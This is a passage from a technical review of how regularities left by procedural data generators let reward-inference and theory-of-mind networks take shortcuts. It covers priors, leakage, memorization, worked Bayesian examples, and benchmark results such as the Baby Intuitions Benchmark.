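# Generator Artifacts as Shortcuts in Procedurally Generated Reward-Inference Data

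## What is generated reward-inference data, and what is trained on it?

Reward inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, a robot or a figure in a simulated maze. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, a reward function expresses the agent's aim by assigning a number to each situation, or state, and sometimes to each action. The agent tries to collect a high total. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passed through in one run, usually with the actions it took there. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behavior, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from trajectories and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

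A few trajectories are rarely enough to identify an agent's reward. Someone who walks into a kitchen may want coffee, water, or some quiet. People interpret such behavior using their experience of other people. Meta-learning gives a network comparable experience by training it on many related tasks, so that it can handle a new one from little data. In reward inference, each task is an agent with its own reward.

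Agents with known aims are hard to find in large numbers, so researchers write programs, called generators, to make them. A generator samples a world, a goal or reward, an agent and the agent's trajectory to produce labeled examples. An inferrer is a network trained on many generated agents to output a new agent's goal or reward, or predictions that depend on it. Generators leave regularities in where goals lie, how long trajectories run and which goals are common. A network can score well by using these regularities instead of inferring intent from behavior. Few experiments test for this directly in meta-learned reward inference, and much of the evidence comes from neighboring work on theory-of-mind models (networks that model other agents' aims and beliefs), imitation learning (networks that copy demonstrated behavior) and synthetic reasoning datasets.

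### Why researchers generate the data

Researchers generate this data mainly because each example can be labeled with the agent's true reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behavior alone cannot reveal both what an agent wants and how it plans, because many pairings of a reward with a planner produce the same behavior. An agent that always walks away from the coffee may dislike coffee, or may like it and plan badly. Researchers must either assume how agents plan or learn it from cases where the reward is known. In a simulation, the reward is always known because the program picks it before the agent moves.

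Simulation also avoids the cost of collecting real-world demonstrations. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations covering real-world variety, such as every type of doorknob, can be prohibitively expensive to collect. For each of 1,280 simulated robot tasks, Schwarzer and colleagues used 100 trajectories and 10,000 reward-labeled states, for a total of 12.8 million labels.

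Some tasks need less data. When the robot arm only had to reach a point, 80 tasks with 1,000 labeled states each were enough for a policy that closed 79% of the initial distance to the goal, compared with 92% for 1,280 tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could collect datasets this small by hand. Researchers still need a generator for harder problems. When the arm had to pick up an object and place it, the same cut in the number of tasks reduced performance from 72% to 27%.

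### A generator in four steps

A simple and much-reused example comes from Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Their program works as follows.

1. It samples a world: a grid of 11 by 11 cells with up to four walls between random endpoints, four different objects in random cells, and a random starting cell for the agent.

2. It samples a reward. Each agent gets four numbers, one per object, from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one. A concentration parameter controls how evenly the total spreads. Rabinowitz and colleagues set it to 0.01, and at that value nearly the whole total lands on a single object, so each agent has one favorite and barely cares about the other three. Every move also costs 0.01, and walking into a wall costs 0.05.

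3. It builds an agent that plans by value iteration. This method gives each cell a value, namely the best total reward the agent can still collect from there, and keeps updating these values from neighboring cells until they stop changing. The agent then always takes the move with the best prospects and picks at random between equally good moves. It sees the whole grid and makes no mistakes.

4. It runs the agent and records each state and action until the agent steps on an object or 31 steps have passed.

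The choices made at each step determine the agent population, which is the set of simulated agents, with their planners, errors and rewards, that a generator can produce. A higher concentration parameter would produce agents that value two objects almost equally, and a weaker planner would produce agents that make mistakes. In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues widened the population by raising the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which then generally headed for the closest object, whatever it was.

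### From past episodes to a forecast

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained an inferrer called the ToMnet, short for Theory of Mind neural network, on these agents. It has three parts. A character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up to form the agent embedding. Two numbers were enough for the embeddings of the goal-driven agents described above. A mental-state net processes the current episode so far, which helps when an agent's behavior depends on what it has seen during the episode. The basic goal-inference experiments leave this net out because the ToMnet makes its predictions at the first step in a new world. A prediction net combines the embedding with the layout of the new world to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up consuming, and the cells where it will spend its time.

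Training compares the forecasts with what the agent did and adjusts all the parts together. For the goal-driven agents, training ran for two million batches of 16.

The labels never include the reward itself. Even so, when Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the two-number embeddings of 100 agents, the agents' favorite objects were clearly visible. They describe this as effectively few-shot inverse reinforcement learning, which seems fair, though strictly the ToMnet is a theory-of-mind model and need not represent rewards as such. The embedding holds whatever helps predict the agent's behavior. In the mixed population, it also captured how reluctant an agent was to walk far. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in the next world, but the prediction was less certain if the agent had taken the closest object.

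Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the network's forecasts beat chance even when it was given no past episodes. It predicted that agents would move away from corners and, when walled in with only one object in reach, would consume it. These predictions reflect a prior stored in the network's weights, which is sensible here because any competent agent in such a world would act that way. But the training objective doesn't distinguish regularities in how agents pursue goals from regularities in how the program lays out its worlds. The network can learn either, since both lower the loss.

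### When the output is a reward

Meta-inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function itself. *Generalize and Guide* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from few demonstrations, divides the methods into gradient-based methods, which learn a good starting point for the reward function, and context-based methods, which learn a hidden variable that represents the task.

Xu and colleagues use the gradient-based approach. They assume that the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward, so that better trajectories are more likely but worse ones remain possible. A network with parameters θ outputs the reward. For each training task, the method takes a gradient step on a few demonstrations, φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L measures how badly the current reward explains them and α is the step size. It then changes θ so that φ better explains other demonstrations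 of the same task. After many tasks, a few gradient steps from θ are enough to reach the reward of a typical task, and in this sense θ works as a prior over what agents want. One of their two test domains, SpriteWorld, has a generator that picks three of 100 game images (161,700 combinations), scatters them over random terrain, makes one the goal and treats the other two as obstacles. The test used a second map with the same objects in new places, so that a network that had memorized the demonstrated path would fail. Most of the rival meta-learning networks fitted the original map but did poorly on the new one. This is direct evidence from meta-learned reward inference, but it is limited because the second map came from the same program, so the test could not detect reliance on a regularity that all SpriteWorld maps share.

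*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a context-based method called PEMIRL. One network reads a single demonstration and infers a hidden variable m, which might correspond to a goal position. A second network takes m, a state and an action, and outputs a reward. In the basic setup, the second network could ignore m, so Yu and colleagues add a term that favors high mutual information between m and the trajectories the reward produces (roughly, one should be able to tell m from the behavior). The demonstrations carry no task labels, and the method has no access to how common each task is. The demonstrations are still generated by simulated agents that learned from the true reward, in tasks that vary the goal position in a maze, the walking direction of a four-legged "ant" or the target of a robot arm. *Meta-Inverse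 Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the same setup to very large groups of interacting agents.

The main advantage of a reward over a prediction or a copied policy is that it still applies when the environment changes. Yu and colleagues showed their system a demonstration in a maze and then moved the barrier to the other side. Policies that imitated the demonstration kept heading the old way and scored about −29, where zero would be perfect and an expert scored −5.4. A new agent trained on the inferred reward found the new way around and scored −9.0.

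The same property makes mistakes more harmful, because a wrong forecast is a single error, whereas a wrong reward becomes the target of an agent that searches for the highest score. Schwarzer and colleagues found that where their labeled states did not cover every region a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit. Thin coverage caused those peaks, rather than a regularity of the generator, but an inferrer that relied on such a regularity would pass its error to the next agent in the same way.

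### What recent generators vary

Schwarzer and colleagues' system is the closest recent case to this setting because it learns to map behavior to reward directly from labeled pairs. Its generator varies the goal position and, more unusually, how behavior relates to the goal. Some simulated arms act at random much of the time. Others reach for a point displaced from the goal, circle around a wrong point, or only gesture toward the goal in a task that requires moving an object. When the system saw only gestures, policies trained on the rewards it inferred closed 82% of the distance, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. The system also came close to the ceiling on an older gridworld benchmark with six types of flawed demonstrator.

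Goal recognition is a closely related task in which the output is a goal from a list. In *GRAML*, Shamir and Mirsky (2025) train simulated agents on a set of base goals, record pairs of trajectories and label each pair by whether both lead to the same goal. The network learns a distance between trajectories and can then recognize a new goal from one example. Their generator randomizes the agents' first steps and deletes parts of the trajectories, so the training data includes complete and incomplete trajectories of many lengths. They evaluate the method in six environments, including grid mazes, parking and a robot arm.

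Other recent work varies the agents' company more than their goals:

- *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on intention labels that come straight from the environment, such as "intends to pick up an onion" in the cooking game Overcooked.
- *ToMCAT* (2025) reuses the ToMnet's embeddings for teammates.
- In the system of Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, each agent learns to infer goals and beliefs from its own trajectories and then applies the skill to others.

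Language models can also simulate the agents. *FSPO* (2025) treats inferring a user's reward function as meta-learning and trains on over a million preferences from synthetic users. Its personalized answers won 87% of comparisons for synthetic users and 70% for real people. This drop is consistent with the network having learned quirks of the synthetic users, but the two figures come from different evaluations, and real people may be harder to please.

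The reward-inference methods share the assumption that deployment follows the training distribution. Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both draw each new task from the same distribution as the training tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best possible answer given the observed behavior, provided that there is enough data, the network is flexible enough, and behavior in deployment follows the training distribution. With generated data, that distribution is whatever the program produces, including its quirks.

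### Shortcuts and artifacts

Models trained on generated data can learn shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but drops to random guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned location instead of shape. Either feature was enough to classify every training picture, so the training data didn't show which one the network was meant to use.

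The terms can be defined somewhat more narrowly for generated agents. An artifact is a statistical regularity that comes from how the generator was written rather than from how agents pursue goals. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artifact, so it succeeds on data from the training generator and fails when the artifact is absent. Testing on held-out examples, the usual precaution in machine learning, does not expose such a shortcut, because those examples come from the same generator and contain the same artifact. Generating more data does not help either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts in large image collections do not disappear as the datasets grow. This should be even more true of a generator, because every further million examples repeats the artifact exactly.

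## When is using a regularity of the generator an error?

An inferrer that uses an artifact will do better on the generator's data than one that ignores it, because in that data the artifact really does carry information about the goal. Using it becomes an error only when the inferrer moves to a setting where the same information is wrong. Bayes' rule shows how this works. For a reward r, a trajectory t and a world w,

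p(r | t, w) ∝ p(r | w) × p(t | r, w).

The prior, p(r | w), is how often the generator pairs that reward with that world. The likelihood, p(t | r, w), is how probable the trajectory is for an agent with that reward in that world. The generator's code fixes both, including any quirks its author never noticed. In a small enough world, researchers can compute the posterior on the left-hand side exactly and use it as the standard for judging an inferrer. We call this the reference posterior.

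### Training leads to the generator's posterior

Suppose an inferrer gives each possible reward a probability q(r | t, w). Its log loss on an example is −log q for the true reward, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Averaged over all the generator's examples with the same trajectory and world, the loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the reference posterior, the uncertainty that remains after perfect reasoning. The inferrer can't change it. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the inferrer's probabilities are from the reference posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when the inferrer reproduces the generator's posterior, including its artifacts.

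*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) applies this argument to networks trained across many tasks. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) gives a short proof for meta-learners that receive labeled examples. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for networks that infer a simulator's hidden parameters, and a reward is one such parameter.

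The result describes an ideal case, in which some setting of the network's weights represents the Bayesian solution and training finds it, as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) shows that with a finite dataset, the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the frequencies in the sample. These may differ from the frequencies in the program.

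On small problems, trained networks come close to Bayes-optimal behavior. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) followed networks as they learned to predict draws from a three-way distribution and to choose between two slot machines. Separate training runs differed early on, but all converged to nearly Bayes-optimal behavior. The nearest evidence from models of other agents comes from Rabinowitz and colleagues, who trained ToMnets on agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five possible moves. After one or five observed moves, the ToMnet's predictions approximated the exact Bayesian ones, and a ToMnet trained on one agent population applied the prior it had learned there to other populations.

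The argument applies most directly to inferrers that learn from reward labels with log loss. An inferrer that minimizes squared error converges to the posterior mean of the reward, which depends on the prior in the same way. Xu and colleagues' gradient-based method does not output a posterior, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

Held-out examples from the training generator can't expose a shortcut, because the reference posterior uses the artifact and no inferrer has a better expected score on that data than the reference posterior. If two inferrers interpret behavior equally well, the one that also relies on the artifact will score higher.

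### A worked example

Suppose a generator puts two objects in a grid, a decoy and one that the agent is rewarded for reaching. In 80% of worlds the rewarded object is farther from the start than the decoy, perhaps because the programmer wanted to avoid very short trajectories. The inferrer sees the first few steps of a path, and these steps are three times as likely if the agent wants the near object as if it wants the far one.

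Before the agent moves, the odds are 1 to 4 against the near object. The path multiplies them by 3, which gives 3 to 4. As a probability, this is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43.

If the generator had placed the goal near and far equally often, the same path would give the near object a probability of 0.75, and the best guess would switch from the far object to the near one.

The expected log loss for this path, in natural logarithms, shows what training rewards:

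| Probability given to the near object | Goal farther away in 80% of worlds | Even placement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

A network that started out judging by the path alone would output 0.75, and training would push that output down to 0.43. "Far" is the right guess for 57% of such paths on the training generator, but for only 25% under even placement.

A longer path reduces the damage. If the agent's next steps favor the near object by another factor of 3, independently of the first ones, the trained posterior rises to 0.69, compared with 0.90 under even placement. After a third such stretch, the figures are 0.87 and 0.96. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* gives the general result that a Bayesian predictor's total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, is at most log(1/P), where P is the prior probability of the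 true task. For an agent that wants the near object, this limit is 1.61 under the lopsided generator and 0.69 under the even one. The limit does not grow with the number of observations, so the extra loss matters less as they accumulate, but it can still matter when an inferrer sees only one or a few demonstrations. If the generator never makes some object the goal, P is zero, the limit is infinite, and no amount of behavior will lead a Bayesian inferrer to that goal.

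### Valid priors, mismatched priors and leakage

Whether 0.43 is a mistake depends on why the goal tends to be far away and whether the same holds where people will use the inferrer.

A **valid prior** also holds in the setting where the model is used. If people in some building cross the room four times out of five, the right answer there is 0.43, not 0.75. One can check this by collecting cases from that setting in which the goal is known, for instance by asking people what they were after, and comparing how often each goal occurs in each kind of layout with the generator's frequencies. About 30 cases would usually be enough to tell 80% from 50%.

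A **mismatched prior** fails this comparison. Often there are no labeled cases from the setting of use, and the best substitute is a sensitivity check, which means changing the frequency in the generator, recomputing the reference posterior or retraining the inferrer, and seeing which answers change. If an answer stays the same whether the goal is far away in 20% or 80% of worlds, a mismatch will do little harm. If the answer changes, it depends on a number that the programmer may have picked without much thought.

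**Leakage** occurs when the label affects the input through the generator's code rather than through the agent's choices. One can test for it by rerunning the generator with the same random numbers and agent moves but a different goal. Anything in the input that changes is leakage. This test requires access to the code but no data from the setting of use, so it makes sense to run it first.

The boundary between a prior and leakage is less clear than these definitions suggest. Suppose one program scatters two objects and then chooses the farther one as the goal 80% of the time, while a second chooses the goal and then places it farther away 80% of the time. Their data can be identical, and an inferrer will then output 0.43 for both. Only the second program leaks, because swapping the goal moves its objects but leaves the first program's layout unchanged. This difference matters more for the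 programmer than for the network. The 80% in the first program amounts to a claim about what agents want, which someone could check, whereas in the second it is a by-product of the placement code. Leakage can also enter through the way the program records a trajectory, and it then distorts the likelihood, which no correction to the prior will fix.

A harder case is a generator that usually puts the cups in a closed cupboard next to the sink. When a person walks to that cupboard, the inferrer outputs "cup". In homes that keep their cups there, this is a valid prior, and a human guest would make the same guess. In an office that keeps its cups by the coffee machine, the prior is mismatched. Neither case involves leakage, because the generator's placement of the cups doesn't depend on what the person wants. It would be leakage if the generator put the cups there only in episodes where the person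 wanted one. If the cups were also visible on an open shelf, the inferrer could then identify the goal before the person took a step.

Now suppose the person arranged the kitchen and keeps favorite things within reach. The layout then depends on what the person wants, and a generator that copied this by placing favorites nearby would fail the goal-swap test. But the dependence comes from the person's earlier choices, so it isn't an error for an inferrer to use it. The safest approach is to simulate the arranging, so that the layout results from the agent's behavior. Placing favorites nearby directly is quicker, but a programmer who does this should at least check that they are nearby about as often as in real kitchens. An inferrer trained on the generator with distant goals would have learned the opposite of what is true in this kitchen.

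Even a valid prior can be wrong about a particular person. If 80% of people do want the far object, an inferrer that reports only its best guess will misread everyone who wants the near one and takes the path in the example. Its probabilities are correct on average, but all of these errors fall on people with unusual goals. Reporting 0.43 instead at least makes it possible to wait for more steps or to ask.

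### Why an inferrer needs some prior

An inferrer must be trained with some prior because of the ambiguity between what an agent wants and how it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward can fit a person's behavior, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Their one-line proof pairs the reward with a planner that produces the observed behavior regardless of the reward.

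Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, and if the agent plans optimally, observing it in enough different environments resolves most of the other ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even with unlimited observation, because it concerns how the agent plans. Because of it, whatever a system does based on the behavior alone, some reward compatible with that behavior makes the system's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

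The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, which here means the one that the shortest computer program can express. Armstrong and Mindermann find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- The person values each action purely for its own sake and always takes the most valued one.
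- The person dislikes each of these actions and always picks the worst option.

Simplicity is not enough to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. This is enough to establish the point without Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones. Their argument for that claim is informal. They argue that a sensible explanation would have to specify human biases in great detail, and they rely on an intuitive notion of a reasonable programming language.

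People still infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. In a generator, the code supplies these assumptions. The choice of planner determines the likelihood, and the choice of rewards determines the prior. A prior over rewards is useful even when the planner is known because, as Xu and colleagues note, the rewards relevant to a task are a small fraction of those that could be defined on raw images.

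Placing goals evenly is therefore also a prior. The 0.75 in the worked example is right for someone who thinks near and far goals are equally common, but it is no more neutral than the answer another prior would give. Programmers can remove leakage from a generator, but it will always have some prior, which they can only choose more carefully.

### When the demonstrations become unnecessary

At the extreme, a regularity tells the inferrer so much that it can ignore the demonstrations. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorization problem. A meta-learner receives a few examples D of a task and then a query x. For a ToMnet, the examples are past episodes and the query is a new world. Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

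I(ŷ ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the network's answer, θ is its weights, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that, for a given query, swapping the examples for those of a different task would not change the answer. This does harm when the correct answer for a new task does depend on the examples.

Their experiments come from regression and image classification, so the results carry over to reward inference only by analogy. In one of them, a network sees a picture of a rotated object and must output its angle relative to a standard pose. The network also receives examples that show the standard pose for that object. With only 50 objects in training, a network can memorize their poses, recognize the object in the picture and ignore the examples. It then fails on new objects. The test error of a common method, the conditional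 neural process, was 8.48, compared with 2.89 for a version designed to prevent memorization. The networks that memorized also had lower training error than the ones that used the examples, so choosing the network with the lowest training error would select one that memorized.

Another experiment is closer to leakage. Each task is a sine wave with its own height, and the network has to predict points on it. The methods did well when the query didn't include the height. Yin and colleagues then added a code to the query that identified the height, and the networks learned to use the code and ignore the example points. When the codes were random at test time, the conditional neural process had an error of about 0.9, compared with about 0.1 for the corrected version. A network can learn the same shortcut in reward inference if the generated data reveal which goal was sampled.

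In image classification, the usual precaution is to shuffle the labels between tasks. If a character has label 3 in one task and label 17 in the next, the network cannot answer from the query alone. When a class keeps the same label across tasks, a network can memorize the pairing, as *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024) also explains. Yin and colleagues fixed the labels in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and gave the network one example of each of 20 characters. A standard meta-learner, MAML, got 7.8% right on new characters, where chance is 5%. With an added penalty on the information stored in the weights, it got 83.3% right. Ordinary weight decay, which keeps weights small, did not solve the problem in the pose experiment.

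Shuffling isn't always possible. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) notes that designing tasks this way takes a lot of work and depends heavily on the problem. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, where nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random. Shuffling is easier in reward inference because a generator can run agents with different goals in the same world, so that the world alone does not determine the goal.

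Memorizing a short list of objects and reading a leaked code need different remedies. Continually sampling new objects would make a memorized list useless but wouldn't stop a leaked code from working. To detect either problem, Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on the training tasks before the network had adapted to any examples. High accuracy then, with low accuracy on new tasks, indicated memorization. An inferrer can be expected to have some accuracy without demonstrations, since a valid prior also provides it.

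### When the simulator is wrong

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem in amortized Bayesian inference, where a network trains on simulated data with known parameters and then estimates the parameters behind new data in a single pass. The method is called amortized because the heavy computation needed for training is spread over all later uses. None of the studies below infers rewards, though one infers hidden properties of human decision-makers.

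A network can do worse than the reference posterior suggests. In the worked example, the inferrer's output matches what its generator implies. But *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that when a network is given data unlike its training data, its output can deviate even from the simulator's own posterior. The output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

Schmitt and colleagues measured this drift in a model of reaction times, whose parameters describe how quickly a person gathers evidence and how much they need before deciding. They compared the network with a slower method that computes the posterior from scratch for each dataset. The two agreed almost perfectly on clean data, with a discrepancy of 0.25. When very fast guesses made up 10% of the responses, the discrepancy rose to 2.66. With very slow responses instead, it was 0.55. The slower method used the same wrong model,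 so the increase comes from the network and not from the model's assumptions.

A wrong prior can cause the same kind of drift. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to estimate two averages from 100 observations, then tested them on averages from a different prior. The networks did poorly compared with the exact posterior, even though that posterior used the same outdated prior. This is likely because 100 observations outweigh a wrong prior in an exact calculation, whereas the networks had seen few training examples near the new averages. An inferrer may likewise misjudge rare goals both because it gives them a low prior probability and because it has trained on few examples of them. If a generator placed the goal near the start in only one world in a thousand, the network might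 misread even a long and unambiguous path to a near object simply because it had seen too few such worlds.

Some repairs increase the error caused by a wrong prior. One popular approach trains the network to produce similar internal summaries of simulated and real data. In a test by Elsemüller and colleagues, networks learned to restore blurred handwritten digits. When the new images contained unfamiliar noise, aligning the summaries cut the error from 0.33 to as little as 0.21. When the digits came from a different collection, which amounts to a wrong prior, alignment raised the error from 0.25 to between 0.31 and 0.39. Alignment discards the parts of the data that conflict with the simulator, which are the parts that could have corrected the prior. Since many artifacts are errors in the prior, aligning simulated trajectories with real ones could strengthen an inferrer's reliance on them.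 In a simpler task, one of the aligned networks also failed badly on the new data while performing well on simulated data, so testing on the simulator would have missed the failure.

Detecting unfamiliar data would help with some of this. Schmitt and colleagues train the network's summaries to follow a known distribution, then check whether the summaries of real data follow it too. In a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, five time series were enough to detect a wrong simulator almost every time. A mismatched prior over goals may be harder to detect. In the worked example, every path that occurs under even placement also occurs under the lopsided generator, so only the proportions across many cases would reveal the mismatch.

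Other repairs address different parts of the problem:

- O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, use unlabeled real observations to learn a model of how reality differs from the simulator.
- *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) penalizes answers that violate Bayes' rule on real data. It made networks much more robust to a wrong prior with as few as four unlabeled data points, in a setting where three other methods failed. But it restores the posterior of the assumed model, so in the worked example it would bring a drifting network back to 0.43 and not to 0.75.
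- *PriorGuide* (2025) replaces the prior after training. On a two-parameter test problem, a network trained with a uniform prior closely matched the correct posterior for a new one.

With only two possible goals, replacing the prior takes simple arithmetic. Dividing the trained odds of 3 to 4 by the generator's prior odds of 1 to 4 gives 3 to 1, the odds that the path itself supports. Multiplying this result by the new prior odds completes the replacement, but the user has to know the right prior. The correction also can't add a goal that the generator never used, and it doesn't change the likelihood or remove any leakage from the recorded trajectory.

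## How does the placement of goals give the answer away?

In the worked example, the rewarded object was farther from the start than the decoy in 80% of worlds. A skew like this can be a side effect of generator code with a sensible purpose, such as a check that the agent can reach its goal.

### Placement rules that mark the goal

Placement is harmless if the program scatters the objects first and then picks the goal without regard to where they landed. Rabinowitz and colleagues' gridworld works this way, so an object's position carries no information about whether the agent likes it.

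Placement can give the goal away when the code treats the goal differently from the decoys, as each rule below does. The figures come from made-up cases with one goal and one decoy.

- The program redraws any world in which the goal is very close to the start, because a two-step trajectory shows little. Suppose a fifth of the cells are too close. Decoys still land there a fifth of the time and goals never do, so a close object is always the decoy. A network that sees only the layout can then pick out the goal 60% of the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5).
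- The program redraws worlds in which the agent can't reach the goal, but doesn't check the decoy. Any object behind a closed wall is then a decoy. Real agents may well want things they can't reach, and an inferrer trained on this data would learn that they never do.
- The program keeps the decoy off the agent's path, since the agent might otherwise step on it by accident and end the episode. If one object lies on the way to the other, it must therefore be the goal.
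- The program places the goal first and fits the decoy in afterwards. The order alone does no harm, but it does when the objects also have to keep their distance. Take a grid of 11 by 11 cells in which the decoy must be at least four rows or four columns from the goal. A goal in the center leaves 72 cells for the decoy, and a goal in a corner leaves 105. When one object is in the center and the other in a corner, the odds are therefore 105 to 72 that the central one came first, which makes it the goal 59% of the time.

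The spacing rule is the easiest of the four to miss, because it seems to treat both objects alike. All four rules count as leakage under the goal-swap test described earlier, since a different goal would have led to a different layout. They stop leaking if the program picks the goal only after the layout has passed its checks and the checks apply equally to every object.

### Object or location

An object's position can also be confused with its identity across several episodes of the same agent. If the agent's favorite object is a red ball that is always on the left, "it goes left" and "it goes to the red ball" explain its past behavior equally well. Only a world with the objects swapped can separate the two explanations. The developmental psychologist Amanda Woodward used this swap in a 1998 study of infants aged five and nine months. The infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball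 on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, which suggests that they had expected it to follow the ball.

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned this design into a test for neural networks. The agent is a simple shape in a grid of 10 by 10 cells, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials, which show how the agent behaves, and a test trial. In the preference task's familiarization trials, the agent always starts from the same cell and goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects trade places for the test trial. In the expected ending, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place. In the unexpected ending, it goes to the usual place and so reaches the other object.

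The network predicts the agent's behavior step by step, and its largest error in a trial is the measure of surprise. The network gets a pair right if that error is larger for the unexpected ending. Guessing gives a score of 50%, while a network that has learned which object the agent likes should score near 100%, and one that has learned the location should score near 0%.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 such pairs for each task. They controlled the distances so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer to the agent or farther away, since otherwise a network might pass by always predicting the nearer object. But in an older version of another task, about unreachable goals, the object locations differed between the two endings. One baseline's published score, 42.8%, comes from that version, and they predict that the baseline would do better on the corrected one.

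The networks train on 28,000 separate episodes, all with expected endings:

- In 10,000 episodes, the agent walks to a single object somewhere in the grid.
- In another 10,000, it chooses between two objects and sticks to its choice. Their locations vary, but both are always very close to the agent's starting cell.
- In 4,000, there is one nearby object, and a new agent replaces the first at some point.
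- In the last 4,000, a removable barrier shuts the agent in. The agent uses a key to open the barrier and then walks to the object.

To pass the preference task, a network has to combine what it learned about walking from the single-object episodes with what it learned about preferences from the choice episodes.

### What the networks learned

Like the ToMnet, the three main baselines summarize an agent's past trials as an embedding. BC-MLP and BC-RNN use behavior cloning (BC), or learning to copy actions, to predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP encodes 30 randomly chosen moments separately and averages the encodings, while BC-RNN processes the moments in order. Video-RNN also processes them in order, but predicts the next frame of the video.

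The table below also includes two later models. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, used a transformer that processes video. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built IRENE, which receives each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. Bortoletto and colleagues report the scores, which are the percentages of pairs each model got right.

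| Task | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | BC-MLP | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 47.6 | 26.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multi-agent | 48.2 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficiency: path control | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficiency: time control | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 56.5 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
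| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental: irrelevant barrier | 78.2 | 77.0 | 55.2 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 56.8 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

The multi-agent task tests whether a network ties a preference to one particular agent. The inaccessible-goal task tests whether it allows for an agent whose favorite object is walled off. The efficiency tasks are about taking short paths, and in the time control, both endings take the same amount of time. The instrumental tasks are about fetching a key only when a barrier encloses the object.

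BC-MLP scored 26.3% on the preference task, far below chance. In about three out of four pairs, the network's error was larger when the agent went to its usual object. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded a preferred location, which they find surprising because the training episodes showed agents following an object from place to place. The averaging may have contributed, since an average over an agent's positions mostly records where the agent went.

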